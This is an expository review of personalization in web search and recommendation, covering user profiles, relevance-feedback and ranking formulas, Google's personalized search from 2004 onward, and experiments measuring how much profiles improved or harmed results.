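# Personalization in search, recommendation and AI research assistants: what user profiles have improved and harmed

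## What a user profile is, and how search engines came to keep one

Personalization in search and recommendation means changing what a person sees using stored information about them. The usual argument for it begins with short queries. Someone who types "IR" may want papers on information retrieval (the study of how to find documents in large collections), an explanation of infrared light, Ingersoll-Rand's share price, or a page from Iran, where web addresses end in ".ir". *Personalizing Search via Automated Analysis of Interests and Activities* (Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz, 2005) opens with this query because no single list of results can serve all of these searchers well. They thought search engines at the time covered the range of meanings competently but were poor at identifying which one a person meant.

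A searcher can easily fix an ambiguous abbreviation like "IR" by typing the two full words. But in an earlier study, Teevan and her co-workers found that people disagree about results even when their stated intent is almost identical. One person looking for "key papers in information retrieval" and another looking for "important papers in information retrieval" did not choose the same pages. Adding words to the query would not obviously distinguish these two people, but information about them might.

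### What a profile holds

A user profile is a stored description of one person's interests, drawn from what they state or do. The simplest kind is a list of words, each with a number that is high if the word appears often in the person's reading. Gauch, Speretta and colleagues, in *User Profiles for Personalized Information Access*, also survey profiles that weight topics instead of words, and profiles that link related words in a network. Some profiles also include age, country or education.

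Explicit feedback is information a person gives the system on purpose, for instance by filling in a form or rating a page. Implicit feedback is behavior that the system treats as a sign of interest, such as clicks, reading time or repeated queries. Explicit feedback takes effort, and many people won't provide it. Those who do may describe themselves inaccurately, and their answers go out of date as their interests change. Implicit feedback takes no extra effort but is harder to interpret, because people click by mistake and leave pages open without reading them. Gauch and colleagues nevertheless judged that systems using implicit feedback work as well in practice as those that ask for feedback, or better.

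Profiles also differ in the period they cover. A long-term profile draws on weeks or years of activity, a short-term profile only on the current session. Gauch and colleagues give the example of a musician who researches music on the web every day and one day starts looking up hotels and flights for a vacation. Her long-term profile should still show music, but the short-term profile is the better guide while she plans the trip, and the system should discard the travel searches once she is home. This is difficult to get right because a session contains little evidence and people change tasks without notice. Search Engine Roundtable's *Personalized Search & Search History* (2005) reports a harder version of the problem, which Tim Mayer of Yahoo raised at an industry conference that year. If someone buys a country music CD as a Christmas gift, the purchase looks to the system like a sign that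 the buyer enjoys country music.

To keep a profile of each user, a system has to tell one person from another. A login does this fairly reliably and works across computers, but users have to register and sign in. A cookie, a small identifying file that a website leaves in the browser, requires no action from users, but it identifies a browser rather than a person. The system therefore combines the activity of two people who share a user account on one computer into a single profile, and splits the activity of someone who uses two computers between two profiles.

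### Changing the query, or re-ranking the results

A system can apply a profile before or after the search. In query modification, the system rewrites the query first, so a retrieval researcher's "IR" becomes "information retrieval". In re-ranking, it fetches the same results for everyone and then reorders them for each person. When the researcher searches for "IR", the home page of SIGIR, the main conference on information retrieval, moves up and the Iranian pages move down.

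Modifying the query can bring in pages that the original would never have found, but a wrong guess about the person makes the whole list wrong. Re-ranking does less damage because every fetched result stays in the list, but it cannot add new pages. If the engine fetches 50 results and the right page would have come 51st, reordering will not help. Teevan and colleagues preferred re-ranking for practical reasons. The profile could stay on the user's own computer, which protected privacy. The program could do heavy calculation because it handled only a small set of documents. Experimenters also needed ratings only for the top results, whereas testing query modification might require ratings for any page on the web.

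Both methods descend from relevance feedback, which Joseph Rocchio worked out in the 1960s for SMART, an experimental retrieval system. The searcher issues a query, marks some of the results as relevant or not, and the system runs a revised query. Rocchio treated queries and documents as lists of word weights and computed

new query = α × old query + β × average of the relevant documents − γ × average of the non-relevant documents

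where α, β and γ set how far each part counts. Words common in the approved documents gain weight, and words common in the rejected ones lose it. The marked documents amount to a very short-term profile, which lasts for one query. The weakness is the marking, which web searchers seldom bother to do.

Teevan and colleagues kept the arithmetic of relevance feedback and dropped the marking. They treated everything on a person's computer (web pages viewed, email, calendar items, documents) as if the person had marked it relevant. Their starting point was BM25, a standard scoring formula, which in outline multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a document by a weight for that word and adds up the products. Without any feedback the weight is log(N/n), where N is the number of documents on the web and n the number that contain the word, so rare words count for more. With a profile of R personal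 documents, of which r contain the word, the weight becomes

w = log [ (r + 0.5)(N − n + 0.5) / ((n + 0.5)(R − r + 0.5)) ]

Suppose, for example, that "retrieval" and "infrared" each occur in 1,000 of a million web pages. Without a profile, both words have a weight of about 6.9, in natural logarithms. Suppose also that a researcher has 1,000 documents on her machine, of which 200 contain "retrieval" and none contain "infrared". With these documents as her profile, "retrieval" has a weight of 5.5 and "infrared" −0.7. If she searches for "IR" and the system scores the words around it in each result's title and summary, pages about retrieval rise in the ranking without her telling the system anything about her interests.

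Whether the new order is better is a separate matter, and researchers need a number for it. Many use normalized DCG (for "discounted cumulative gain"), a score from 0 to 1 for a ranked list, higher when the most relevant results stand nearer the top. Each result at rank i receives a gain G(i), for instance 1 if the searcher judges it relevant and 0 if not, and the formula discounts gains further down the list:

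DCG = G(1) + G(2)/log₂ 2 + G(3)/log₂ 3 + … + G(k)/log₂ k

normalized DCG = DCG / DCG of the best possible order

A relevant page at rank 4 contributes half of what it does at rank 1, because log₂ 4 is 2. Rank 2 carries no discount, because log₂ 2 is 1. If the retrieval researcher finds the first and fourth of four results relevant, the list's DCG is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. The best order would put both relevant results at the top, for a DCG of 1 + 1 = 2, so the list scores 1.5/2 = 0.75. Moving the fourth result to second place raises the score to 1. For a chemist who wants only the third result, the original list scores 0.63. The researcher's re-ranking moves that result to fourth place and lowers the chemist's score to 0.5.

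A common variant divides by log₂(i + 1) instead. It gives the researcher's original list a score of 0.88, while the first formula gives 0.75, so scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same version.

### Profiles before personalized web search

The idea of a user profile predates the web by decades. In 1958, Luhn's *A Business Intelligence System* described a machine that would read every document entering an organization and send each one to the people who needed it. Luhn, who worked at IBM, complained that offices circulated paper widely to be on the safe side and so swamped everyone. In his design, each "action point" (a person, a department or a larger unit) first described its work and the information it wanted. The machine reduced this text to a pattern of characteristic words, did the same to each new document, and compared the two. When they were similar enough,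 a printer at the recipient's desk produced the title, author and serial number. The recipient could dial the number for an abstract, and dial again for the whole document.

Luhn called this selective dissemination. His design started with an explicit profile and updated it implicitly. Whenever a recipient accepted a document, the machine added the document's word pattern to the profile, and it also added the patterns of the recipient's own queries. The older a pattern was, the more closely a new document had to match it, so old interests faded. Luhn's design existed only on paper, but services followed, first at IBM and then elsewhere. *The Development of SDI Services* (East, 1968) traced them back to his article.

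In 1994 Paul Resnick, John Riedl and colleagues built GroupLens, which compared people with one another rather than with documents, as Luhn's machine had. It worked on Usenet, a network of discussion groups whose readers faced far more articles than they could read. Readers rated articles from 1 to 5. GroupLens predicted a reader's rating of a new article from the ratings given by others whose past ratings rose and fell with that reader's, and it gave the closest matches the most weight. This method, called collaborative filtering, needs no analysis of the text, so it works equally well for films or songs. But it cannot predict ratings for an item that nobody has rated yet, and it predicts poorly for a person who has rated almost nothing.

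Other programs of the 1990s ran alongside the browser and monitored its use. Letizia, among the first to rely on implicit feedback, recorded which pages a person visited and bookmarked, and suggested links on the current page that might interest them. Syskill & Webert asked for ratings of links instead, and could also turn a profile into a query for the search engine Lycos. WebMate and Personal WebWatcher highlighted promising links or refined search words. These programs could record far more of a person's activity than any single website could, including how long they spent on each page. According to Gauch and colleagues, the drawbacks were that people had to install them and that a profile on one computer could normally be used only there. A search engine avoids both problems because users come to it anyway and it can record their queries and clicks on its own servers, but it can't record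 everything else they do.

By then search engines also had a ranking method that could take a person's interests into account. PageRank, the method on which Google began, scores a page by the links that point to it, with links from important pages counting for more. Qiu and Cho (2006), in *Automatic Identification of User Interest For Personalized Search*, explain it through an imaginary surfer who at each step follows a random link on the current page with probability d, and otherwise gets bored and jumps to some other page:

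PR(p) = d × Σ PR(q)/L(q) + (1 − d) × E(p)

The sum runs over all pages q that link to p, L(q) is the number of links on page q, and E(p) is the chance that a jump lands on p. PR(p) is the probability that the surfer is on page p. In ordinary PageRank, a jump is equally likely to land on any page, and every user gets the same scores.

Taher Haveliwala's topic-sensitive PageRank changes only the jump, so that the bored surfer always lands on a page about one topic, such as computers. Pages well linked from that part of the web then score higher. The engine computes one set of scores for each of a few broad topics, and a personalized PageRank mixes them in proportion to one person's interests. Qiu and Cho imagine someone three times as interested in computers as in news, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If page A scores 4 on computers and 1 on news, and page B scores 2 and 5 (again invented figures),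 A ranks first for this person, with a total of 3.25 to B's 2.75. With the weights reversed, B leads by 4.25 to 1.75. The method appeals to search engines because it takes little extra computation to personalize the ranking. The engine computes a handful of scores per page in advance, then only has to calculate a weighted sum for each person.

Qiu and Cho proposed inferring the topic weights from a person's past clicks, by finding the mix of topics that best reproduces the pages the person has visited. They used topics because a person clicks on far too few pages for their interest in each of billions of pages to be estimated separately. They also had to correct for the search engine's influence, a problem for every profile made from clicks. People mostly click results near the top, so a click reflects the ranking as well as the person's taste. As a rough correction, they drew on an earlier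 study by Cho and Roy and assumed that visits through a search engine grow with the 9/4 power of a page's score, whereas a random surfer's visits would grow in proportion to the score.

### Google Personalized Search, 2004 to 2026

Google's first version, a test in its Labs section in March 2004, used explicit feedback. Search Engine Journal reported that users could choose interests from 13 categories and 200 subcategories, then use a slider to set how strongly those interests affected the results. In its press release, which survives on Scoop as *Google Introduces Personalized Search Services*, Google gave the example of a search for "bass", which would show music enthusiasts different sites from those shown to people who had declared an interest in the outdoors.

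Google did not keep the checkboxes. On 28 June 2005 Google (2005) announced a new Labs experiment that ordered results by the account holder's past searches, with no form to fill in. The announcement again used the example "bass", but this time a history of music searches determined which results ranked higher. At the conference in August 2005 Marissa Mayer, then a Google executive, said people had not liked half-personalized results, and the slider was dropped. She estimated that perhaps 3 to 5% of results might change with a user's preferences. Jim Rainey of the rival engine Ask Jeeves expected personalization to matter most in searches of people's own email, chats and files, and had reservations about using it on ordinary web results. He said that keywords are already fairly specific, that only a minority of queries contain words with two meanings, and that a wrong guess can make results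 worse.

Over the next four years Google extended the service in steps:

| Date | Who received personalized results | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | Volunteers in Google Labs | Interests the user selected |
| June 2005 | Account holders who signed up in Labs | Past searches |
| November 2005 | Account holders, outside Labs | Past searches |
| February 2007 | Many more account holders, through sign-ups for other Google services | Past searches and other recorded preferences |
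| December 2009 | Everyone, unless they opted out | Account history, or up to 180 days of searches and clicks tied to a browser cookie |

The November 2005 release simply re-ranked results by topic, so a search for "fly fishing" would tilt a later search for "bass" toward the fish (Search Engine Watch, *Google Personalized Search Leaves Google Labs*, 2005). In February 2007, Google merged personalized results with its personalized homepage for anyone signed in (Kamvar and Mayer, *Personally speaking*, 2007). Kamvar, who led the engineering, wrote that his searches for "dolphins" brought up the Miami football team, while a marine biologist colleague got the animals. He also warned that users might at first notice no difference. The larger change was that signing up for any Google service, including Gmail, now brought people into personalized search, and Search Engine Land expected many more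 users as a result (*Google Ramps Up Personalized Search*).

Hearst's (2009) textbook chapter, *Personalization in Search*, reported that most web search engines still gave everyone the same results. Google was an exception, and in December of that year it began to personalize results even for people who had not signed in. According to eWeek's *Google Opens Personalized Results to All*, the company would keep up to 180 days of these users' queries and clicks under an anonymous cookie unless they opted out. In five years, the service had gone from a form that volunteers filled in to a default that many people probably never noticed. For signed-out users, it relied on the cookie, which cannot tell members of a household apart.

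Google's account of how much a searcher's history affected results changed over time. In *Some thoughts on personalization* (2011), Amit Singhal, a senior search engineer at Google, called the effect "subtle, but important". In his example, an apple farmer who often visited pages on farming would be more likely to see results about the fruit than about the computer company. Singhal denied that Google aimed to make results mirror the searcher. That same year, Eli Pariser's book spread the term "filter bubble" for the claim that personalization shows people more and more of what they already believe or like without their noticing. Singhal also conceded that Google's best guess about a searcher was sometimes wrong, and gave this as a reason to keep the results page varied.

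By September 2018, personalization was no longer important in Google search. Google told the broadcaster CNBC that "there is very little search personalization", and that what remained used the searcher's location or the immediate context of a prior search, as Schwartz reported in *Google admits it's using very limited personalization in search results*. Google had tested personalization at length and found that it very rarely improved results. Pandu Nayak, who led ranking, said a query usually carries "so much context that the opportunity for personalization is just very limited". Rainey had made a similar objection in 2005. Google repeated the point in a 2019 white paper on disinformation, according to Search Engine Journal. In August 2021 its spokesman Danny Sullivan called personalization "extremely light" and fairly rare in ranking, according to Search Engine Roundtable.

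These statements are hard to compare because Google changed its definition of personalization. In 2011 Singhal called location and the preceding query "context" and used "personalization" only for a person's interests and contacts. In 2018 Google said that little personalization was left, and counted location and the previous search as that remainder. By Singhal's definition, the amount left in 2018 would be close to zero. Google appears to have kept a short-term profile and dropped most of the long-term one, at least for ranking web pages. It gave no measurement with either statement and had an interest in both. In 2011 it was defending a product, and in 2018 personalized feeds were causing trouble for Facebook and Twitter. Nayak's explanation is still plausible, since he was conceding that years of work had yielded little.

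Google still uses long-term profiles. It says on its help page about personalization that it may reorder some results for signed-in users based on their past activity, or move videos above websites for someone who usually watches videos. It offers a link to see the same search without personalization, and says the two lists sometimes look identical. For AI search, the company now asks for much more than a search history. On 23 November 2026, in *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours*, Stein (2026) invited users to connect Google Wallet, Drive and the Gemini assistant to Personal Intelligence, an opt-in feature that tailors the answers in AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search.

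## Experiments in which searchers rate their own results

Google gave no measurements with its statements about how much personalization helped. Researchers had begun measuring this years earlier, and their most direct method was to have searchers rate their own results. A person chooses a query and marks each of the top 40 or 50 results as highly relevant, relevant or not relevant to what they personally want. The experimenters can then score any ordering of those results against the ratings, usually with normalized DCG, without showing anyone the reordered list.

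Traditional tests of search systems try to remove personal differences. At the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared evaluations, an expert judge works from a description of the searcher's need, written in detail so that any two judges will agree. For the topic "osteoporosis", the relevant documents are those on how potassium, magnesium, fruit and vegetables in the diet affect bone density in elderly people. But two people who type only "osteoporosis" into a web search engine may want different pages.

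In *Beyond the Commons* (2005), Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz asked 15 Microsoft employees to rate the top 50 results for about ten queries each. Participants repeated some searches they had noted in a diary that day and picked other queries from a prepared list of general topics such as "cancer" and "web search". They wrote down what they wanted from each query and saw the results in random order so that the search engine's ranking would not influence them.

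When several people rated the same results, their ratings agreed 56% of the time. Agreement was above 94% at TREC and 85% in an earlier study of web search, although the rating scales and list lengths differed. Some of the disagreement came from different goals, as when one person searching for "cancer" wanted treatments and another wanted the sign of the zodiac. But people also disagreed about results for "Microsoft", even though all three described their goal in almost the same words, as information about the company. Of the 50 results, 31 were relevant to at least one of them, but two or more gave the same rating to only six of those 31. The company's home page was the only result that all three rated equally relevant.

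The search engine's ranking predicted searchers' ratings mainly near the top. Over the whole list, the correlation between a result's position and its rating was −0.66 (negative because ratings fell further down the list). Among results 21 to 50 it was −0.07, indistinguishable from zero. Many results that people wanted were below the first ten, where searchers seldom look, so re-ranking could help by moving them up.

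### The potential for personalization

Good results may end up low in the list for two reasons. The engine may be failing to find what everyone wants, which a better shared ranking would fix. Or people may want different things, so no single list can satisfy them all. In *Potential for Personalization*, Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz (2010) separated the two by comparing the best single list for a group with the best list for each member. The difference in quality is the potential for personalization.

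Their worked example uses two people who rated ten results for "slr digital camera". A relevant result has a gain of 1 and a highly relevant one a gain of 2. Five of the ten results had some value to at least one of the two:

| Page | Web rank | Gain for A | Gain for B | Sum | Rank in best shared list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canon product page | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| About.com, professional cameras | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
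| About.com, camera gallery | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Wikipedia, "Digital single-lens reflex camera" | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Wikipedia, "DSLR" | 7 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The best list for A starts with A's four relevant pages, and the best list for B starts with the "DSLR" page. Each scores 1 by definition. The best shared list ranks pages by the sum of their gains for A and B. With the base-2 formula from the previous section, A's DCG on the shared list is 1 + 1 + 0.63 + 0 + 0.43 = 3.06. A's maximum is 3.13, so the list scores 0.98 for A, although the paper gives 0.97. B gets 3.5 out of a possible 3.63, or 0.96. Sharing a list lowers both scores only slightly, so the potential for personalization is only about 0.03.

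In the paper, the search engine's actual ranking scores 0.52 for A and 0.23 for B. Applying the same formula to the ten listed gains gives about 0.88 and 0.65. The printed scores may be lower because they also took account of relevant pages further down. Either way, these two people would benefit far more from one better shared list than from separate lists.

As more people share a list, even the best shared list suits each of them less well, because every new member brings different preferences. In the 2005 ratings, the best shared list improved DCG by 23% over the search engine's ranking, and the best individual lists improved it by 38%. Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz called the sample small in *Characterizing the Value of Personalizing Search* (2007), and their curve for groups of up to six people rested on five queries. Dumais gave larger figures from explicit ratings in a later talk, *The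 Potential for Personalization in Web Search* (2016), with a 46% improvement from better ranking in general and 70% with personalization added. If a perfect individual list scores 1, these percentages put the search engine at about 0.59 and the best shared list at about 0.86, so roughly two-thirds of the possible improvement required no knowledge of the individual.

Even the remaining third is an upper limit, because each person's ideal list is built from the same ratings used to score it and so always scores perfectly. If someone marks a page relevant on Monday but would have marked it irrelevant on Tuesday, the calculation counts that inconsistency as personal taste, although no profile could predict it.

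The 2010 paper repeated the calculation with two kinds of implicit feedback: clicks from about 2.4 million searches over a week in October 2007, and the similarity between search results and the documents on 59 employees' computers. The estimated potential for personalization was larger with document similarity than with ratings. It was smaller with clicks, probably because people with different interests still click the top results. Both curves flattened as the groups grew toward 23 people, so the loss in quality from sharing a list does not seem to rise indefinitely.

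### From a person's files to a new ranking

A search engine cannot build the ideal list because it does not have the searcher's ratings. Teevan and colleagues' 2005 algorithm was designed to approximate that list from the contents of the searcher's computer. It first indexes these contents, roughly 10,000 to 100,000 items per participant. When the person searches, it fetches the top 50 results and takes the words near the query terms in each title and summary.

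The weight of each word comes from relevance feedback, where the usual formula is

w = log [ (r + 0.5)(N − n − R + r + 0.5) / ((n − r + 0.5)(R − r + 0.5)) ]

N and n have the same meaning as before, while R and r here count only documents that the searcher has marked relevant. The formula assumes that the relevant documents belong to the collection. A person's email does not belong to the web, so the researchers enlarged the collection to include it, replacing N with N + R and n with n + r. Several terms then cancel, which leaves the weight given in the previous section:

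w = log [ (r + 0.5)(N − n + 0.5) / ((n + 0.5)(R − r + 0.5)) ]

The example in that section used counts for the whole web. The version that performed best counts only the search results, so N is 50 and n is the number of titles and summaries containing the word. It also restricts the profile to personal documents that match the query. Suppose the retrieval researcher searches for "IR" and 1,000 of her documents match. "Retrieval" and "infrared" each occur in 10 of the 50 results, but 400 of her documents contain "retrieval" and only 2 contain "infrared". In natural logarithms, the weights are

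retrieval: log [ (400.5 × 40.5) / (10.5 × 600.5) ] ≈ +0.9

infrared: log [ (2.5 × 40.5) / (10.5 × 998.5) ] ≈ −4.6

A word found in about a fifth of the searcher's documents would have a weight near zero, because a fifth of the results also contain it. The weight therefore measures how the searcher differs from the average person who types the same query, which may explain why counts from the results worked better than counts from the whole web.

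The program scores each result by adding up the weights of its words, counting a word each time it appears. If "retrieval" and "infrared" were the only words with weights, a result containing "retrieval" twice would score 1.9 and one containing "infrared" once would score −4.6. The program then sorts the results by score to produce the personalized list.

This list uses none of the search engine's information about the pages, so the researchers merged it with the original ranking. They scored each position in the original ranking by the chance that a result there is relevant, estimated from all the other queries in the test. That chance falls steeply after the first couple of results, so merging leaves the top results roughly where they were and personalizes the lower ones more heavily.

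### How much the profile added

Teevan and colleagues tried 67 versions of the algorithm on 131 queries rated by 15 Microsoft employees. For the 2010 paper they collected ratings from 125 employees, which gave them 699 queries, counting a query again for each person who rated it. They also tested a much simpler profile based on behavior. It moved pages the person had already visited to the top, followed by pages from sites the person tended to visit. Average normalized DCG was as follows:

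| Ranking | 2005 paper, 131 queries | 2010 paper, 699 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the person's files, mail and pages | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Pages and sites visited before | – | 0.53 |
| Search engine's ranking, the same for everyone | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Search engine's ranking merged with the profile | 0.58 | 0.59 |

In the 2005 tests, richer profiles did better. A profile made only of past queries did no better than no profile. Viewed web pages helped a little, everything indexed in the past month helped more, and the full index was best. Using a rich profile mattered more than analyzing the full text of the search results, which is convenient because the program can get titles and summaries without downloading pages.

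No profile alone beat the ranking that everyone gets, though both kinds of profile clearly outperformed a plain text-matching formula with no profile. The ranking that everyone gets draws on links between pages and on the words other sites use to describe them, so it reflects the judgments of many people. A list based only on a profile leaves out this information, which was a better guide to which pages were good than one person's files.

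Merging the two sources raised the score by 0.02 in both papers, less than a twentieth of the improvement that a perfect list for each person would have produced (more than 0.4). Both gains were statistically significant (p < 0.05 in 2005 and p < 0.01 in the later paper). The later figure probably overstates how certain the result is, because it was calculated as if the 699 queries were independent, although they came from 125 people and included only 119 different queries.

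The 2010 results also complicate the finding about richer profiles. A simple record of visited pages and sites scored 0.53, well above the 0.47 for the full text of everything on the computer, and adding the text to the record did not significantly improve the score. In 2005, however, merging visited sites with the search engine's ranking had made no significant difference. A profile's size is evidently a poor guide to its value. It also matters whether the data records what a person chose or only what they have read, and whether the engine's ranking already contains the same information.

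Results got worse for some queries, which the averages don't show. In 2005 no version of the algorithm consistently beat the search engine, although for each query at least one version did. Personalization improved the results for "discount hotel London" and "trebuchet" but not for "habanero chiles". Short and ambiguous queries seemed to gain more, but 131 queries were too few for the researchers to establish this reliably.

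### A larger gain over a weaker ranking

Qiu and Cho reported much larger improvements for their topic-based PageRank. They recorded six months of Google searches by ten people in the computer science department at the University of California, Los Angeles, an average of 256 queries each. They used each person's clicks to calculate that person's weights for 16 broad topics. They took the ten most frequent queries in the data, including "java", "music" and "Athens 2004". For each query, each participant looked at ten randomly chosen matching pages and selected those relevant to them, 3.1 on average.

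Qiu and Cho measured the average rank of the pages participants selected, weighted by how likely each person was to issue the query in real life. Averaged over queries, the personalized ranking was 33% better than a baseline of topic-sensitive PageRank with equal weights for all topics. A version that also used the words of the query to guess its topic was 25% better than the baseline. Qiu and Cho were surprised that the version with more information did worse, but thought the difference too small to interpret. The improvement ranged from about 7% for one participant to more than 70% for another.

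These percentages are not comparable with the gain of 0.02 that Teevan and colleagues found, because Qiu and Cho compared their method with other forms of PageRank, which score pages by links alone, rather than with a full commercial ranking. A commercial engine would probably never have placed most of the randomly chosen pages near the top. Teevan and colleagues also found that profiles had a clear advantage over plain text matching, but most of that advantage disappeared in comparison with a complete search engine.

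Qiu and Cho's more useful result may be that their method needs little data. They simulated users who were interested in three topics and had clicked 100 results. The method's estimates of the topic weights were off by about 30%, but it put only 5% of the pairs among the top 20 pages in the wrong order. A rough profile can therefore be good enough for ranking. However, the simulated users behaved exactly as the method assumes, and real users may not.

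### Who rated, and under what conditions

All the participants in the Microsoft studies worked for one company, and those in Qiu and Cho's study belonged to one university department. Searchers in general probably disagree more about results than colleagues do, so the Microsoft ratings may understate the potential for personalization. But the prepared queries suited the staff (one was "c# delegates", about a programming language), and office workers' computers hold an unusual amount of material for building profiles. Someone who does little on a computer would have a thinner profile and might gain less.

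The rating task also differed from normal searching, in which people look at a few results, change the query and move on. Participants rated at least 40 results in random order, and opened a page only when the title and summary were not enough. The algorithm scored the same titles and summaries, which may have favored it. Teevan and colleagues acknowledged that the ratings only approximate what would satisfy someone in a real search. They found no overall difference between the ratings for prepared queries and for participants' own, which is some reassurance that the prepared queries did not distort the results.

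Another problem is that participants' own queries repeated searches they had made the same day, so the index could already contain pages they had opened during those searches. If it did, the profile had information about the right answers that it would not have for a new question. More than half of the 131 queries in the 2005 test were participants' own, compared with only 98 of the 699 in the later test. The gain from merging was the same size in both tests, so this problem does not seem to account for it.

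In *Personalizing Web Search using Long Term Browsing History* (2011), Matthijs and Radlinski considered the 2005 method the most promising of those based on profiles. They were less satisfied with the evidence for personalized search in general, much of which came from a few people rating a few unrepresentative queries. They warned that improvements in such tests do not necessarily carry over to everyday searching. They used ratings of 72 queries only to choose three methods, which they then tested on the ordinary searches of 41 people. This seems the right use for ratings, since judgments collected in advance let researchers explore many alternatives safely, as Dumais noted in 2016. Teevan and colleagues could compare 67 versions of their algorithm without making anyone use the bad ones. They later ran a version of the system with employees for five weeks.

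### Infer the intent, or ask for it

The ratings show that people who type the same query want different things. A search engine could infer what each person wants or help them express it. Teevan and colleagues preferred inference. When they asked participants to explain their queries, the participants often added almost nothing. One explanation of the query "UW" was "information about UW", which could still mean the University of Washington or the University of Wisconsin. Web searchers also rarely used the available tools for refining a query, and other research suggested that people would rather click through several pages than specify exactly what they were looking for.

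This evidence is weaker than it looks because the experiments never compared inferring what searchers meant with a good way of asking them. Participants wrote one description and were asked no follow-up questions. Some descriptions still helped. For example, the person who typed "trailblazer" explained that they meant the Chevrolet, not the basketball team. A system that let them choose between the two meanings would have needed one click and no profile. Offering a choice would also work for searches unrelated to a person's past ones, where a profile is most likely to mislead.

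In a 2005 experiment, the personal profile did better than relevance feedback, even though the feedback came from the participants' complete ratings. The feedback program used those ratings only to adjust the weights of words. Moving the pages people marked relevant to the top would have produced a nearly perfect list. The comparison shows that personal files can supply better words for ranking than a handful of marked pages, but it is little evidence on whether to ask people what they mean.

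Teevan and colleagues still saw a role for asking searchers directly. They suggested a slider to control the amount of personalization, and in 2010 they proposed asking for more detail when a query means very different things to different people. A search engine can combine profiles with asking by making a first guess from the profile and letting the searcher correct it.

Language models have made it easier for a system to ask users questions, since it can now use ordinary words and understand the answers. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues at Google consider such questions most important when a system has little history for a user. Their method starts with a complete user profile, generates questions that the profile can answer, and removes the answers one at a time. It then trains a model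 to reverse the process by asking the questions that would restore the missing information. They report that this training made the model significantly better at finding out what users prefer.

Questions still take the user's time, and some are unwelcome. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) treats this as a trade-off. It represents what a person wants as a set of yes-or-no features. The assistant asks about some of them, one question each, and guesses the rest. The person benefits when the output is close to what they want, but loses something with every question. The assistant knows how preferences are distributed among people in general, but can learn about this person only by asking. In one of the paper's examples, a person may not want to reveal their exact financial status. When questions are unwelcome like this, the best number to ask can be small even if the guesses are poor.

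In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate a phone on a user's behalf, profiles only partly improved this trade-off. When agents saw more of the user's history, they inferred preferences better and asked fewer questions that the history already answered. They did not get better at recognizing what the history left open, and they hardly improved on preferences that they could learn only by asking.

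## Search logs: which queries gain from a profile and which lose

The largest of the Microsoft rating experiments covered 699 queries, too few to show which kinds of query gain from personalization. A search engine's log holds millions of queries that people typed for their own reasons, and it records which results each person clicked. Researchers use the clicks in place of relevance ratings. They build profiles from the earlier days in the log, re-rank the results of searches from a later day, and check whether the pages each person clicked have moved up.

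Dou, Song and Wen (2007), in *A Large-scale Evaluation and Analysis of Personalized Search Strategies*, applied this design to 12 days of logs from MSN Search, Microsoft's search engine, in August 2006. They sampled 10,000 users in the United States and built profiles from the first 11 days. On the twelfth day, 1,792 of these users searched again, making 4,639 queries. A few weeks later, the researchers downloaded the top 50 results for each query. They no longer found the clicked page among the results for 676 queries, which left 3,963 for the test.

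Their score gives a clicked page at rank j a value of

1 / 2^((j − 1)/4)

A click is worth 1 at rank 1, 1/2 at rank 5, and 1/4 at rank 9. The score is the sum of these values over all test queries, divided by the highest possible total and multiplied by 100. A ranking scores 100 if every clicked page is at the top of its list.

### Five ways to use the same history

The simplest of the five methods assumes that someone who repeats a query wants the same page again:

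score(page) = user's past clicks on this page for this query / (user's past clicks on all pages for this query + 0.5)

Suppose a user has searched for "free mp3 download" before and clicked four times, three times on one site and once on another. The first site scores 3/4.5 = 0.67, the second scores 1/4.5 = 0.22, and every other page scores zero. If the user has never searched for the phrase, all pages score zero and the search engine's order doesn't change.

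The second method is a long-term topic profile. A classifier assigns each page weights on up to six of 67 topics. The profile adds up the topics of all the pages the user has clicked:

profile = Σ (share of the user's clicks that went to the page) × log(U / U(page)) × topics(page)

U is the number of users and U(page) the number who have visited that page. The logarithm reduces the influence of pages that nearly everyone visits, because they reveal little about one person. Each new result then receives a score for how closely its topics match the profile:

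score(page) = profile · topics(page) / (length of profile × length of topics(page))

The score is the cosine of the angle between the profile's list of topic weights and the page's. It is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have no topic in common. Dou and his co-workers give the example of a sports fan who searches for "office". If the fan's profile were 0.9 sports and 0.1 computers (invented figures), a page about a stadium's ticket office, classified entirely as sports, would score 0.99. A page about Microsoft Office, classified entirely as computers, would score only 0.11, although the fan may well want help with the software.

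The third method applies the same cosine to a session profile, the average of the topics of pages the user clicked earlier in the same browser session. The fourth mixes the two topic scores, with a weight of 0.3 for the long-term profile and 0.7 for the session. The fifth uses other people's clicks. It finds the 50 users whose long-term topic profiles most resemble this user's and computes

score(page) = Σ (similarity × that user's clicks on this page for this query) / (Σ that user's clicks on all pages for this query + 0.5)

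The researchers merged each personalized list with the search engine's own list, using a method that combines a page's positions in the two.

### Past clicks helped, and topic profiles did harm

| Ranking | All 3,963 queries | 1,707 queries with clicks beyond the top results |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, the same for everyone | 69.47 | 47.26 |
| User's past clicks on the same query | 70.44 | 49.01 |
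| Similar users' clicks on the same query | 70.42 | 48.97 |
| Long-term and session topics mixed | 68.60 | 46.65 |
| Session topics | 66.78 | 45.17 |
| Long-term topics | 66.74 | 45.85 |

On 57% of the queries, people clicked only the top results, so no reordering could raise the score. Using past clicks to reorder results raised the score by 3.7% on the remaining queries and by 1.4% across all queries. Both gains were statistically significant.

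All of the gain from a user's own clicks came from repeated searches. About a third of the test queries were ones the same user had made before. Where these repeated queries had room for improvement, past clicks raised the score from 45.7 to 59.5 and moved the clicked pages from about eighth place to fifth on average. The method changed nothing on queries that were new to the user. Similar users' clicks barely helped with new queries either, probably because hardly anyone else in the sample had made them. About 90% of the distinct queries were each made by only one user.

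Repeated queries are also common at Yandex, the Russian search company, which estimates that they make up about 25% of its users' queries. But a person who repeats a query is often returning to a page they have already found. Moving that page from eighth place to fifth saves them some scrolling, but it doesn't show that a profile helps with a new question.

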